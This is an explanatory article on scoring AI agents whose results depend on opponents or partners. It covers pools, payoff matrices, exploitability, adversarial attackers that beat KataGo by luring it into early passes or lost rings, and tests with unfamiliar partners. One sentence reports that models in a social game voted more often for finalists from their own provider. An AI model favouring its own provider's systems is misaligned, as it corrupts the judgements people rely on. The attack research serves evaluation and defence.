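# Measuring an AI agent's skill when outcomes depend on its counterparties

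## Why an agent's score is not its skill

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps. Most current agents consist of a language model, a prompt and some tools. Changing any of these can change how the agent performs, so a test measures all three together. Companies and researchers now put agents in settings with other parties, where the agents haggle over second-hand goods, run simulated shops that compete with other shops, trade in markets and play board games.

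In each of these settings, the evidence of an agent's skill is a record of results, such as games won, prices paid or money left at the end of the year. Those results also depend on the other parties. An agent that buys at a low price may bargain well, or it may have met a seller who gives way easily. Measuring skill means working out how much the agent itself contributed to the results. Chess organisers faced the same problem long before AI when they compared players who had met different opponents.

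### The parts of a payoff

A payoff is what one party receives from one match. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026), a paper on agents that improve a library of written skills from one generation to the next, treats it as a function of the agent's own library, the opponents' libraries, the rules of the environment and a random seed. The same idea in general form is

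$$\text{payoff} = u(a, c, e, \xi)$$

where *a* is the agent and *c* its counterparties, meaning every other party whose choices affect the result (opponents, partners, buyers, sellers). The environment *e* covers the rules, roles and starting conditions. The last term, *ξ*, is chance: whatever differs between two matches that are otherwise identical, such as the private information each side receives or the way a tie breaks. An agent's return is its average payoff over many matches. Skill lives in *a*, and the other three terms can each move the return by a large amount.

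An agent's score depends partly on its own skill. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and had them play one another. A network with twice the training compute of its opponent won roughly two thirds of their games. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models did all the buying and selling in a classified market for 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. One broken folding bike, with the same human buyer and seller, sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*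 (2026), each model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one simulated year. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

An agent's score can change a lot when only its counterparty changes. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses older results from the board game Go, in which one version of the program AlphaGo won 70% of its games against another version but only 40% against a rival program, Zen. The effect is as large in bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five language models of the 2025 generation bargained with one another over the same 600 listings. The paper measured each side's share of the surplus, which is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would take. As a buyer, OpenAI's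 o3 captured 61.8% of the surplus from sellers running on DeepSeek-V3 but 32.3% from sellers running on o3 itself.

The vending machine results show the same thing in a market. When Andon Labs put three models at one location as competitors, GPT-6 Sol's average fell by 27%, to $10,530, and Grok 4.7's by 25%, to $7,930. Opus 5.5's fell by only 12%, to $8,094, and it moved from third place to second. Four games and a $164 gap are too little to establish that Opus copes better with rivals than Grok, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the fall in all three models' incomes.

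An agent's score depends on its environment, including the size of the game. Jones estimated that each step up in Hex board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so perfect play on a 9×9 board would take about 2,400 times as much training compute as on a 5×5 board. The environment also includes the agent's seat, the position or role it holds in a match, such as first player, buyer or seller. Moving first is an advantage in Hex, so each pair of agents in Jones's study split its 1,024 matches evenly between the two colours. Sellers have an advantage in the bargaining experiment because they name the opening price. In that experiment, o3 captured 77.0% of the surplus when selling and 47.2% when buying. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) also accounts for seats in a prediction market, where three AI traders buy and sell contracts on whether some event will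 happen. It estimates profit separately for each trading position and compares it with the best short-sighted profit available from that position.

An agent's score also depends on chance. If the stronger Hex player wins two games in three, the weaker player wins a single game one time in three. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo version of the vending test, Claude Opus 5 averages $245 more than Claude Opus 4.7 over five runs, but the margins on those averages are $2,094 and $1,181, so the models' order means very little. Anthropic ran each version of its market twice for this reason, but some questions remained unsettled. Items that Opus offered were about seven percentage points more likely to sell than Haiku's, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

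### How a match differs from an exam

Most tests of AI systems work like a school exam, in which every candidate gets the same questions and their difficulty doesn't depend on how strong the candidate is. In the formula, *c* disappears and *e* is the same for everybody, so any difference in scores comes from the candidates and some luck. Balduzzi and colleagues call this "agent vs task" and contrast it with "agent vs agent", where the task is to beat another agent.

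Fixed tests become less useful when models reach the top marks or the questions leak into their training data. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) therefore introduces a multiplayer game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. A game against other capable agents has no top mark, but its difficulty depends on who else takes part. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes an extreme case. When an agent trains by playing against itself, its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does, so its score can stay flat while its skill rises. The study therefore tested each training run against opponents from all eight of its runs.

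Negotiation is also hard to score because a program can check a mathematical answer or a piece of code, but no comparable check shows whether a negotiator did well. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when one language model bargains with another, the outcome mixes the competence of the first with the variability of the second. They instead tested 13 agents on the same 1,800 episodes against a simulated counterparty whose private limits and rules of behaviour the evaluator knows in full. Differences in the results therefore come from the agents and not from the counterparty. However, the test measures only bargaining against that simulator, and a live seller may respond quite differently to the same tactics.

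### Pools and payoff matrices

When counterparties vary, an evaluator has to keep track of the pool, which is the set of counterparties an agent is tested against and how often it meets each one. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) states its pool exactly. Each episode draws one opponent from a fixed population of game-playing programs, each equally likely to be chosen.

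A payoff matrix is a table of average payoffs with one row for each agent and one column for each counterparty. The one below comes from Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining experiment. Rows are buyers, columns are sellers, and each entry is the percentage of the surplus the buyer captured when the two sides reached a deal.

| Buyer | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
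|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 55.5 | 33.4 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.8 | 49.9 | 36.6 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 40.4 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 38.9 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.6 | 26.8 | 16.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 24.3 |

Changing the seller moves a given buyer's share by 25 to 30 points, and changing the buyer moves the share taken from a given seller by 20 to 29 points. In this experiment, the choice of counterparty mattered at least as much as the choice of agent. The last column averages over a pool in which all five sellers appear equally often, and the ranking depends partly on that mix. DeepSeek-V3 finishes one point ahead of GPT-4.1 because it does better against every seller except Gemini-2.5-Flash. A pool made up mostly of Gemini-2.5-Flash sellers would put GPT-4.1 ahead.

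How to read a matrix also depends on whether the game is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game such as Hex, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a table of one player's results also gives the other's. In a general-sum game such as haggling, both sides can gain or both can lose. In one example from the bargaining study, a buyer will pay up to $1,200 for a used laptop and the seller will take no less than $900, so the surplus is $300. They settle at $1,050, which leaves each of them $150 better off. Within the range from $900 to $1,200, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, but if they fail to agree, both get nothing. A buyer's return can therefore rise because its counterparties are good at closing deals, even if the buyer has not improved.

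### How the better agent can get the lower average

Suppose an evaluator has the average payoffs of two agents, A and B, against two types of counterparty. Each average covers so many matches that luck no longer matters.

| Agent | Payoff against easy counterparties | Payoff against hard counterparties | Share of matches against easy ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 50% | 8.0 |
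| B | 10 | 3 | 90% | 9.3 |

A's average is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.0. B's is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. Anyone who sees only the averages will choose B, although A earns two points more against easy counterparties and one point more against hard ones. The rock-paper-scissors study uses "dominates" for cases like this, where one agent does better than another against every opponent in the population.

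The reversal comes from the pools. If *q* is the share of easy counterparties, B's average is 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 7*q*, which exceeds A's 8.0 when *q* is above five sevenths, about 71%. B can therefore overtake A without improving if it faces more easy opponents. Running more matches on the same two pools would not help, because we would only measure the averages of 8.0 and 9.3 more precisely, and the wrong agent would still rank first.

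Comparisons of agents' overall scores can show Simpson's paradox, described by Edward Simpson in 1951, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The paradox requires groups that differ in difficulty and candidates who face them in different proportions. A fixed exam gives every candidate the same questions, but agents in matches often face different mixes of opponents because they enter a tournament at different times or play whoever is available.

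An evaluator can't detect the problem here from the two overall averages alone. Detecting it takes each agent's average score against each type of counterparty (the payoff matrix) and the proportions in which the agent met them (the pool). With both, the evaluator can also correct the comparison by applying the same counterparty weights to both agents' rows of the matrix.

In the bargaining matrix, the o3 buyer captured more than the GPT-4.1 buyer from each of the five sellers. But the GPT-4.1 buyer would score higher if it met only DeepSeek-V3 sellers (47.1%) and the o3 buyer met only o3 sellers (32.3%).

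### What an evaluator has to settle

A claim that an agent is skilled leaves four questions open: skill at what, against whom, under what conditions, and with how much certainty.

Even a well-run contest can produce scores that don't measure the intended skill. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference that produced 29,571 games in four environments. In one of them, Secret Mafia, the leaderboard could largely reflect which agents kept going when their opponents failed. That ability is useful, but it isn't what people usually mean by social reasoning.

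An agent's counterparties include judges and partners as well as opponents. In Murphy's game, the players vote on the finalists, and models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider. A model's chance of winning therefore depends in part on how many of the voters come from its provider.

An agent's result can change with the conditions of a negotiation even when the participants stay the same. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash captured 17% of the surplus when its spending limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, where a poor bargainer had more room to get by. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that buyers did worse under monopoly with every model it tested.

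*Cattle Trade* (2026), a test based on a game of bluffing, bidding and bargaining, gives each player a rating fitted to match results so that differences between ratings predict who will finish ahead. After only 14 games, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating was still uncertain, at 26.4 ± 4.9. That range includes both the leader's rating of 30.1 and Claude Haiku's rating of 21.8, near the bottom.

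## Deciding what "skill" should mean before measuring it

In the Simpson's paradox example, A scores higher than B when both face the same mix of counterparties, because A does better against every counterparty. When each of two agents does better than the other against some counterparties, the evaluator has to decide what "skill" means.

Researchers use "skill" to mean at least four quantities: an agent's average payoff against a stated pool of counterparties, its worst-case payoff, its payoff with unfamiliar partners, and its distance from a computed optimum. An agent can do well on one and badly on another.

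### Average payoff against a stated pool

Suppose A now competes with a third agent, C. A still earns 12 per match against easy counterparties and 4 against hard ones, while C earns 14 and 1. If a share *e* of the matches is against easy counterparties, the averages are

$$A: 12e + 4(1-e) = 4 + 8e \qquad\qquad C: 14e + 1(1-e) = 1 + 13e$$

Agents A and C both earn 8.8 when 4 + 8*e* = 1 + 13*e*, which gives *e* = 0.6, where *e* is the share of easy counterparties in the pool. If 30% of the pool is easy, A leads by 6.4 to 4.9. If 90% is easy, C leads by 12.7 to 11.2. Saying that C is better than A therefore assumes something about the pool. Weighting the two types of counterparty equally is also an assumption about whom the agents will meet.

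Average payoff is the right measure when the evaluator knows roughly whom the agent will face and those counterparties won't adapt to it. A company whose buying agent deals with thousands of ordinary sellers can estimate *e* from past sales. If the estimate is 85%, the company should choose C. If it is between 50% and 70%, the evaluator should publish the crossing point of 0.6 rather than a ranking, so that each user can compare it with their own mix. Some methods take the weights from an equilibrium of the game the agents play among themselves, which a later section covers.

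### Worst-case payoff and exploitability

An evaluator can also ask how badly the agent does against the counterparty that suits it least. In a two-player zero-sum game, let *u*(*a*, *c*) be agent *a*'s average payoff against counterparty *c*. The best response to *a* is the policy that does best against it, which in a zero-sum game is the one that leaves *a* with the least:

$$BR(a) = \arg\min_{c}\, u(a,c)$$

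The minimum runs over every possible policy, including ones that nobody has written yet. Exploitability compares the result with the value of the game, *v*\*, which is the payoff that optimal play guarantees against anyone:

$$\text{exploitability}(a) = v^* - u(a, BR(a)), \qquad v^* = \max_{a'} \min_{c}\, u(a',c)$$

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this shortfall over the two seats. The seats' game values are negatives of each other, so they cancel in the average, and the evaluator only needs the best response's average winnings across both seats.

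For example, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, because a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against everybody. A bot that always plays rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 1 per round. A bot that plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors has an exploitability of 0.4 per round, because the best response to it, rock, wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%.

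Nobody can compute this sum in a large game, because an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. That is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

Evaluators therefore train an attacker. They freeze the agent, which makes it part of the attacker's environment, and use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find a policy that beats it. Timbers and colleagues tested this in two games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and the trained attackers found between 86% and nearly 100% of it. Against a Texas hold'em bot that always calls, the attackers found only 69%, while an older method built for poker found 99%.

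A trained attacker thus gives a lower bound. If it wins, the weakness exists. If it fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

Exploitability can also fail to distinguish between agents in games that end in a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to beat the agent.

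### Scoring the same bots both ways

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* puts an average-case and a worst-case score side by side. Its pool consists of 43 bots from programming competitions of the early 2000s, some of them weak on purpose. An episode lasts 1,000 rounds, and bots can profit by spotting patterns in each other's play. A player's population return is its average winnings per episode against a bot drawn at random. Its within-population exploitability is the most that any one of the 43 bots wins from it on average:

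$$\text{within-population exploitability}(a) = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{pool}} \big[-u(a,c)\big]$$

The benchmark then subtracts the second score from the first.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| PopRL (trained against the bots and a copy of itself) | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
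| Iocaine (winner of the first competition) | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PhasenBott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Chinchilla 70B (a 2022 language model) | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Biopic | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |

PhasenBott earns more than Biopic against the average bot, but its worst opponent takes three times as much from it as Biopic's does from Biopic. Subtracting exploitability from return puts Biopic ahead, but PhasenBott would lead if exploitability counted less than about 0.48 times as much as return. The ranking by combined score therefore depends on the weight, just as the ranking of A and C depends on *e*.

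Random play is optimal in the worst case, yet it earns nothing even against a bot that always plays rock. Its measured exploitability should also be 0, but it is 9.31, partly because the score takes the largest of 43 noisy averages, which tends to pick the luckiest bot.

Using the bots themselves as attackers takes little compute, but it misses weaknesses that no bot in the pool exploits. To see how much it misses, the researchers trained eight reinforcement-learning attackers against each bot, over millions of episodes, and kept the best result. The trained attackers won 420.3 per episode on average, while the pool's own bots won 316.1, about 75% as much.

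### Attackers in Go

KataGo is the leading open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of it. Each attacker started as a random network and first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more deeply before each move. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies while planning.

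The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

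This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics chip, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, so the three results form a cycle. If a win counts 1, a loss counts 0 and the players share the colours equally, perfect play guarantees an average score of at least 0.5. A player's exploitability is how far its average score falls below 0.5 against the opponent that does best against it. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a program that always resigns.

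KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. The old attacker stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested this defence and two others.

One new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, using a trick that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attacker used 6% as much training compute as KataGo. Another attacker, using a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

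For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program nearly always beat the earlier attackers. A new attacker, using less than 5% of the program's compute, then won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The ring attack beat that program in 78% of games.

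A known attack was much easier to stop. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, explained that the fixes don't generalise because rings can take an enormous number of forms and rarely occur when the program plays itself. Any one attacker finds only one or two of the resulting flaws.

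Newer networks seem harder to exploit, but the evidence is limited. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It cut the original ring attacker's success from 70.4% to 23.9% in games that began from recorded ring positions. However, Ju, Wu and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against their network, a test that earlier defences failed. KataGo's public training run switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026. Its ratings come from games among its own networks, which can't reveal a weakness that all of them share, and there seems to be no published attack on the new networks.

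### How much the worst case should count

The main argument for average-case measures is that real counterparties are rarely perfect attackers. The ring attacker needed a copy of KataGo it could query at will and months of computing on many chips. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. For the three years before their attack, KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were a good guide to what a user would see. Guarding against every attacker can also mean giving up wins against weaker opponents. The random rock-paper-scissors player, for example, only breaks even on average, however badly its opponent plays.

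Worst-case measures matter more once counterparties adapt. A member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, learned the ring strategy by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Other people then used the strategy against several other leading Go programs. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but reusing it took very little effort. A deployed agent often stays the same for months and deals with anyone, which gives counterparties time to find out what works.

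Ordinary matches can miss such a weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker, and a near-optimal player won 0.72 per game from it. A best response to the agent would have won 2.39, slightly more than a best response to an agent that moves at random would win.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found a similar gap in a much larger card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Rubin built an agent that searches ahead, and in one configuration it won 50.5% of games against the reigning champion program, ByteRL. Rubin then trained attackers against both programs. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching agent. This comparison slightly favors the searching agent, which knew its opponent's deck during the attacks but not in the head-to-head games, though that advantage is unlikely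 to explain a gap of 28 points.

Which measure should count for more depends on whether a counterparty would gain enough from beating the agent to study it, and whether it could practise against it. Someone selling a single used bicycle has little reason to probe a buying agent, but a trading firm that meets one agent thousands of times a day has a strong reason to. An evaluator can cover the cases in between by limiting the attacker. Tseng and colleagues do this by asking how much compute an attacker needs, and whether the agent makes losing mistakes that a human wouldn't. A useful report of an attack gives its win rate along with the attacker's training budget, its access to the agent and the agent's own search settings.

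Another way to look for an agent's weak spots is to search for situations in which it goes wrong, as *MADRID*, from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), does. This method involves no training, so it takes less compute than training an attacker, and it can be used on any kind of agent.

### Payoff with unfamiliar partners

Exploitability assumes that the counterparty gains whatever the agent loses. But in the card game Hanabi, players score as a team and rely on each other's hints, because they see everyone's cards except their own. The worst-case payoff is useless here, because a partner who tries to fail can ruin any agent's score. Skill should instead mean the agent's average payoff with partners it didn't train with.

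Agents that practise only with copies of themselves can settle on private signals that nobody else understands. Suppose agent D scores 22 points with its own copy and 9 with other partners, while agent E scores 18 and 17. D scores higher in self-play, but E is the better choice for anyone who has to work with it. The score with other partners is therefore the right measure for an assistant that will work with people or with other companies' agents. For Hanabi and for Overcooked, a cooking game, the rock-paper-scissors benchmark paper suggests testing agents with fixed populations of partners instead of using self-play scores or one-off trials with people.

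Bargaining is partly cooperative too. Any seller can walk away, so a buyer's worst-case result shows only whether the buyer avoids deals worse than no deal. According to the same paper, testing against a population may be the only satisfactory method for games like this, or for games with more than two players, because there is no agreed definition of optimal play.

### Distance from a computed optimum

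None of these scores measures how much better an agent could have done. An evaluator who can compute the best achievable payoff can measure this by subtracting the agent's payoff from it. The gap stays meaningful when new agents join the test, whereas a rank can change.

The evaluator has to say which optimum the gap is measured from. Against the bot that always plays rock, the best possible return is 1,000 per episode, and random play falls short by the full 1,000 even though its exploitability is 0. Distance from equilibrium play measures safety against an unknown opponent, while distance from the best response to a known counterparty measures how well the agent exploited that counterparty.

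The second kind of gap is easiest to compute when the evaluator wrote the counterparties' rules, as with the simulated negotiator described earlier, because the evaluator can then compare the agent with an optimal policy. In a live market nobody knows the other side's rules, so evaluators use partial benchmarks, such as the best short-sighted profit in the prediction-market study. A trader that planned further ahead could beat that benchmark, so a score of 100% would not mean perfect play.

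## Choosing the counterparties

In the earlier example, agent C overtook agent A once easy counterparties made up more than 60% of the pool. Whoever chooses the pool can therefore determine which agent comes out ahead, sometimes without meaning to. In population-based evaluation, the evaluator chooses a fixed pool before seeing any results, plays every agent against every counterparty in it and averages the payoffs.

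### Building a pool

The company whose buying agent deals with thousands of sellers starts by listing the kinds of sellers the agent will meet in use, which it can take from its own records. Some give way quickly, some hold firm, and some need days to answer. The company then finds or builds counterparties of each kind. The developers tune the agent against some of them, and the evaluator keeps the rest for the final test. Nobody uses these held-out counterparties to train or tune the agent. Next, the company fixes how often the agent meets each counterparty. Last, it freezes the list, including the exact version and prompt of any language model on it, so that next year's agent faces the same sellers.

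The agent's score is then a weighted average. If $w_c$ is the share of matches against counterparty *c*,

$$R(a) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{pool}} w_c\, u(a,c), \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

The rock-paper-scissors benchmark weights its 43 bots equally. This favours whichever style of play has the most bots, so adding clones of one bot changes every agent's score.

A company that draws sellers at random from its records gets realistic weights, but it may miss rare kinds of seller. If one seller in a thousand is a cheat, a random draw of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. The evaluator has to add cheats by hand and report the results against them separately, because at a weight of 0.1% they would barely affect the average.

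A frozen pool also lets different laboratories compare their agents. *Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019) provides 100 trained agents or teams for each of its games, so that researchers can test new agents against the same opponents. Song and colleagues chose the best agents they could train, so testing against this pool reveals little about how a new agent performs against weak opponents.

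Pools that contain commercial language models are harder to freeze, because the provider decides how long a version stays available. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from an earlier study of the same test, but Anthropic had already retired it.

### Kinds of counterparty

| Counterparty | Cost | Realism | Repeatability | Main risk |
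|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | Almost none per match | Low, unless the real counterparties also follow fixed rules | Exact, with fixed random seeds | The agent learns the script's habits |
| Earlier versions of the agent | Low, since training produces them anyway | Low | Exact, if the developers saved them | They share the agent's habits and blind spots |
| Rival models | The price of the model calls | High where such models will be the real counterparties | Good until the provider withdraws the version | Results go out of date as new rivals appear |
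| People | Highest | Highest, if they resemble the real users | Low, since people differ and learn | Too few matches, or the wrong people |
| Language models playing people | The price of the model calls | Uncertain without a human comparison | Fair, with the same model and prompt | They are easier to deal with than people |

Many evaluators combine several kinds of counterparty, using cheap ones to narrow the field and expensive ones to check the result. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this with Overcooked, the cooking game in which two players cook and serve soup for a shared score. They first tested their agents with three held-out populations: a model trained to imitate human players, a varied set of agents trained by self-play, and untrained agents that stood in for very poor players. They then had 114 people play with the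 agents online. Fictitious Co-Play, the method that did best with the artificial partners, also did best with people.

Fictitious Co-Play builds a pool by training several agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saving them at the start, middle and end of training. A new agent then learns to work with all the saved versions, which differ in skill. Leaving out the early and middle versions cut the average number of soups delivered with the imitation of a human player from 10.6 to 4.7, and with untrained partners from 8.6 to 1.0.

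### Familiar and held-out partners

An agent can score far higher with the partners it practised with than with new ones. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained Overcooked agents by five methods, each with its own set of practice partners. They then paired every agent with four scripted partners that none of the methods had used. The table gives the average team reward and its standard deviation over five training runs.

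| Practice partners | Score with practice partners | Score with held-out partners |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by self-play | 133.8 ± 151.4 | 63.4 ± 65.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 157.3 ± 134.2 | 40.5 ± 52.2 |
| MEP: agents rewarded for acting differently from one another | 126.1 ± 104.2 | 33.8 ± 37.7 |
| CoMeDi: agents trained to coordinate badly with one another | 313.0 ± 75.0 | 86.3 ± 31.5 |
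| PopPlay: programs that a language model wrote to play in different ways | 211.7 ± 122.1 | 120.9 ± 59.3 |

Fictitious Co-Play's average score fell from about 157 to about 41 with held-out partners, a loss of 74%. Scores varied too much across the five runs to estimate the size of this drop precisely. If the two averages were independent, the difference of 117 would have a standard error of about 64. The direction is clearer, since all five methods scored lower with held-out partners.

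The middle column can't be used to rank the methods, because each was scored with a different set of partners. CoMeDi is far ahead in that column, but PopPlay leads when all the methods are scored with the same partners.

Even the held-out average hides large differences between partners. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 41 across the four scripted partners, but almost all of that came from one of them. It scored 150 with the partner that loads the pot and starts it cooking, 12 with the one that only loads the pot, and 0 with each of the two that only collect and serve the soup, leaving the agent to do the rest.

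PopPlay's lead depends on how the partners are weighted. It averaged 53 with the two serving partners and about 189 with the two loading partners, while CoMeDi averaged about 127 with the serving partners and 46 with the loading ones. CoMeDi would therefore score higher in any pool with more than about two thirds serving partners.

Agents that learn by self-play often settle on the same way of playing, even when their training starts from different random numbers. In Overcooked, the self-play agents mostly loaded onions and rarely collected dishes. An agent that trained with them hardly ever had to fetch an onion, so it hadn't learned to play with a partner that left the onions to it. Teiletche and colleagues found the same in a simpler game where two agents score by meeting at one of four landmarks. Groups of four separately trained agents used only 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in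 one run all four agents went west most or all of the time.

This result is compatible with the success of Fictitious Co-Play in 2021. Strouse and colleagues saved versions of 32 self-play agents, while Teiletche and colleagues used four, and the two studies used different kitchens. A larger set is more likely to include an agent with different habits.

The gap also varies by game. With Fictitious Co-Play it was 45% in the landmark game, 3% in a hunting game and zero in a foraging game, so an evaluator can't correct a score earned with familiar partners by subtracting a fixed percentage.

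### Scores from self-play

A self-play score, which an agent earns with copies of itself, usually overestimates how well the agent will cooperate with strangers, as in the earlier example of agent D. In a zero-sum game, the self-play score carries no information about the agent's strength.

A new partner can still closely resemble the ones an agent practiced with. Some of the held-out partners in the 2021 study came from the same training method as the practice partners, with different random starting points. This is a weak test because partners trained the same way can collapse onto the same few conventions. An agent is less likely to be prepared by accident for a different kind of partner, such as a scripted bot or a person.

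When many agents compete for the same resources, a self-play score can understate an agent's skill. Neural MMO is a simulated world in which 128 agents forage, fight and trade, each with a task such as reaching a place or acquiring an item. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that scored entries in two stages by the percentage of tasks their agents completed.

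| | Copies only | Among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the world | 128 copies of one entry | 14 copies of each of nine entries, plus two untrained agents |
| Maps | 4 | 256 held-out maps |
| Episodes | 32 | 1,800 |
| Winning entry | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Its co-winner | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Next entry | 10.65% | 12.56% |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% |

The winning agents had not changed between the stages, yet their score rose by 48%. Choe and colleagues attribute the rise to the agents facing fewer strong opponents. In the first stage, every agent was a copy of the winner, so each had 127 equally good rivals. In the second stage, each had 13, and most of the other agents were weaker. The rest of the table fits this explanation, because weaker entries had less to gain from facing fewer of their own copies, and they improved much less.

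But the maps also changed, and the winning team had noticed large differences in completion rates between maps, so the four maps may simply have been a hard sample. Separating the two causes would require running both line-ups on the same maps. Without that test, the difference between 25.21 and 17.09 can't be treated as the effect of the rivals.

The copies-only scores are hard to compare even with one another, because each entry played against copies of itself, so better entries faced tougher competition. The second-stage scores allow a much fairer comparison because all nine entries shared one world. The five best entries nevertheless finished in the same order in both stages. The same difficulty arises in markets, where a trader's profit depends on the mix of other traders.

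### Melting Pot and Concordia

The Melting Pot tests change the counterparties while keeping the world the same, which avoids the confusion in Neural MMO. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the design, divides a test into a substrate (the world and its rules) and a background population (agents that the evaluator has trained or written in advance). Developers can train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like but never get access to the background population. The evaluator then puts the two groups together and measures the average return of the developers' agents, which Melting Pot calls the focal population.

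*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes between resident mode, in which the tested agents are the majority, and visitor mode, in which most of the players are strangers. In an eight-player world, for example, an evaluator might test six copies of an agent with two strangers in resident mode, and one copy with seven strangers in visitor mode.

Resident and visitor tests measure different abilities. Suppose a group of agents shares a fishing ground. A resident test with two greedy strangers shows whether the agents can keep cooperating without being exploited. A visitor test shows whether one agent can work out the local custom, such as whose turn it is to fish, and follow it. An agent that insists on its own custom could do well as a resident and badly as a visitor.

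The organisers' report, *Melting Pot Contest*, covers a 2023 competition that used this design to test cooperation with new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers scaled scores so that 1 matched their best baseline agent and 0 matched their worst, which let them average results across different worlds.

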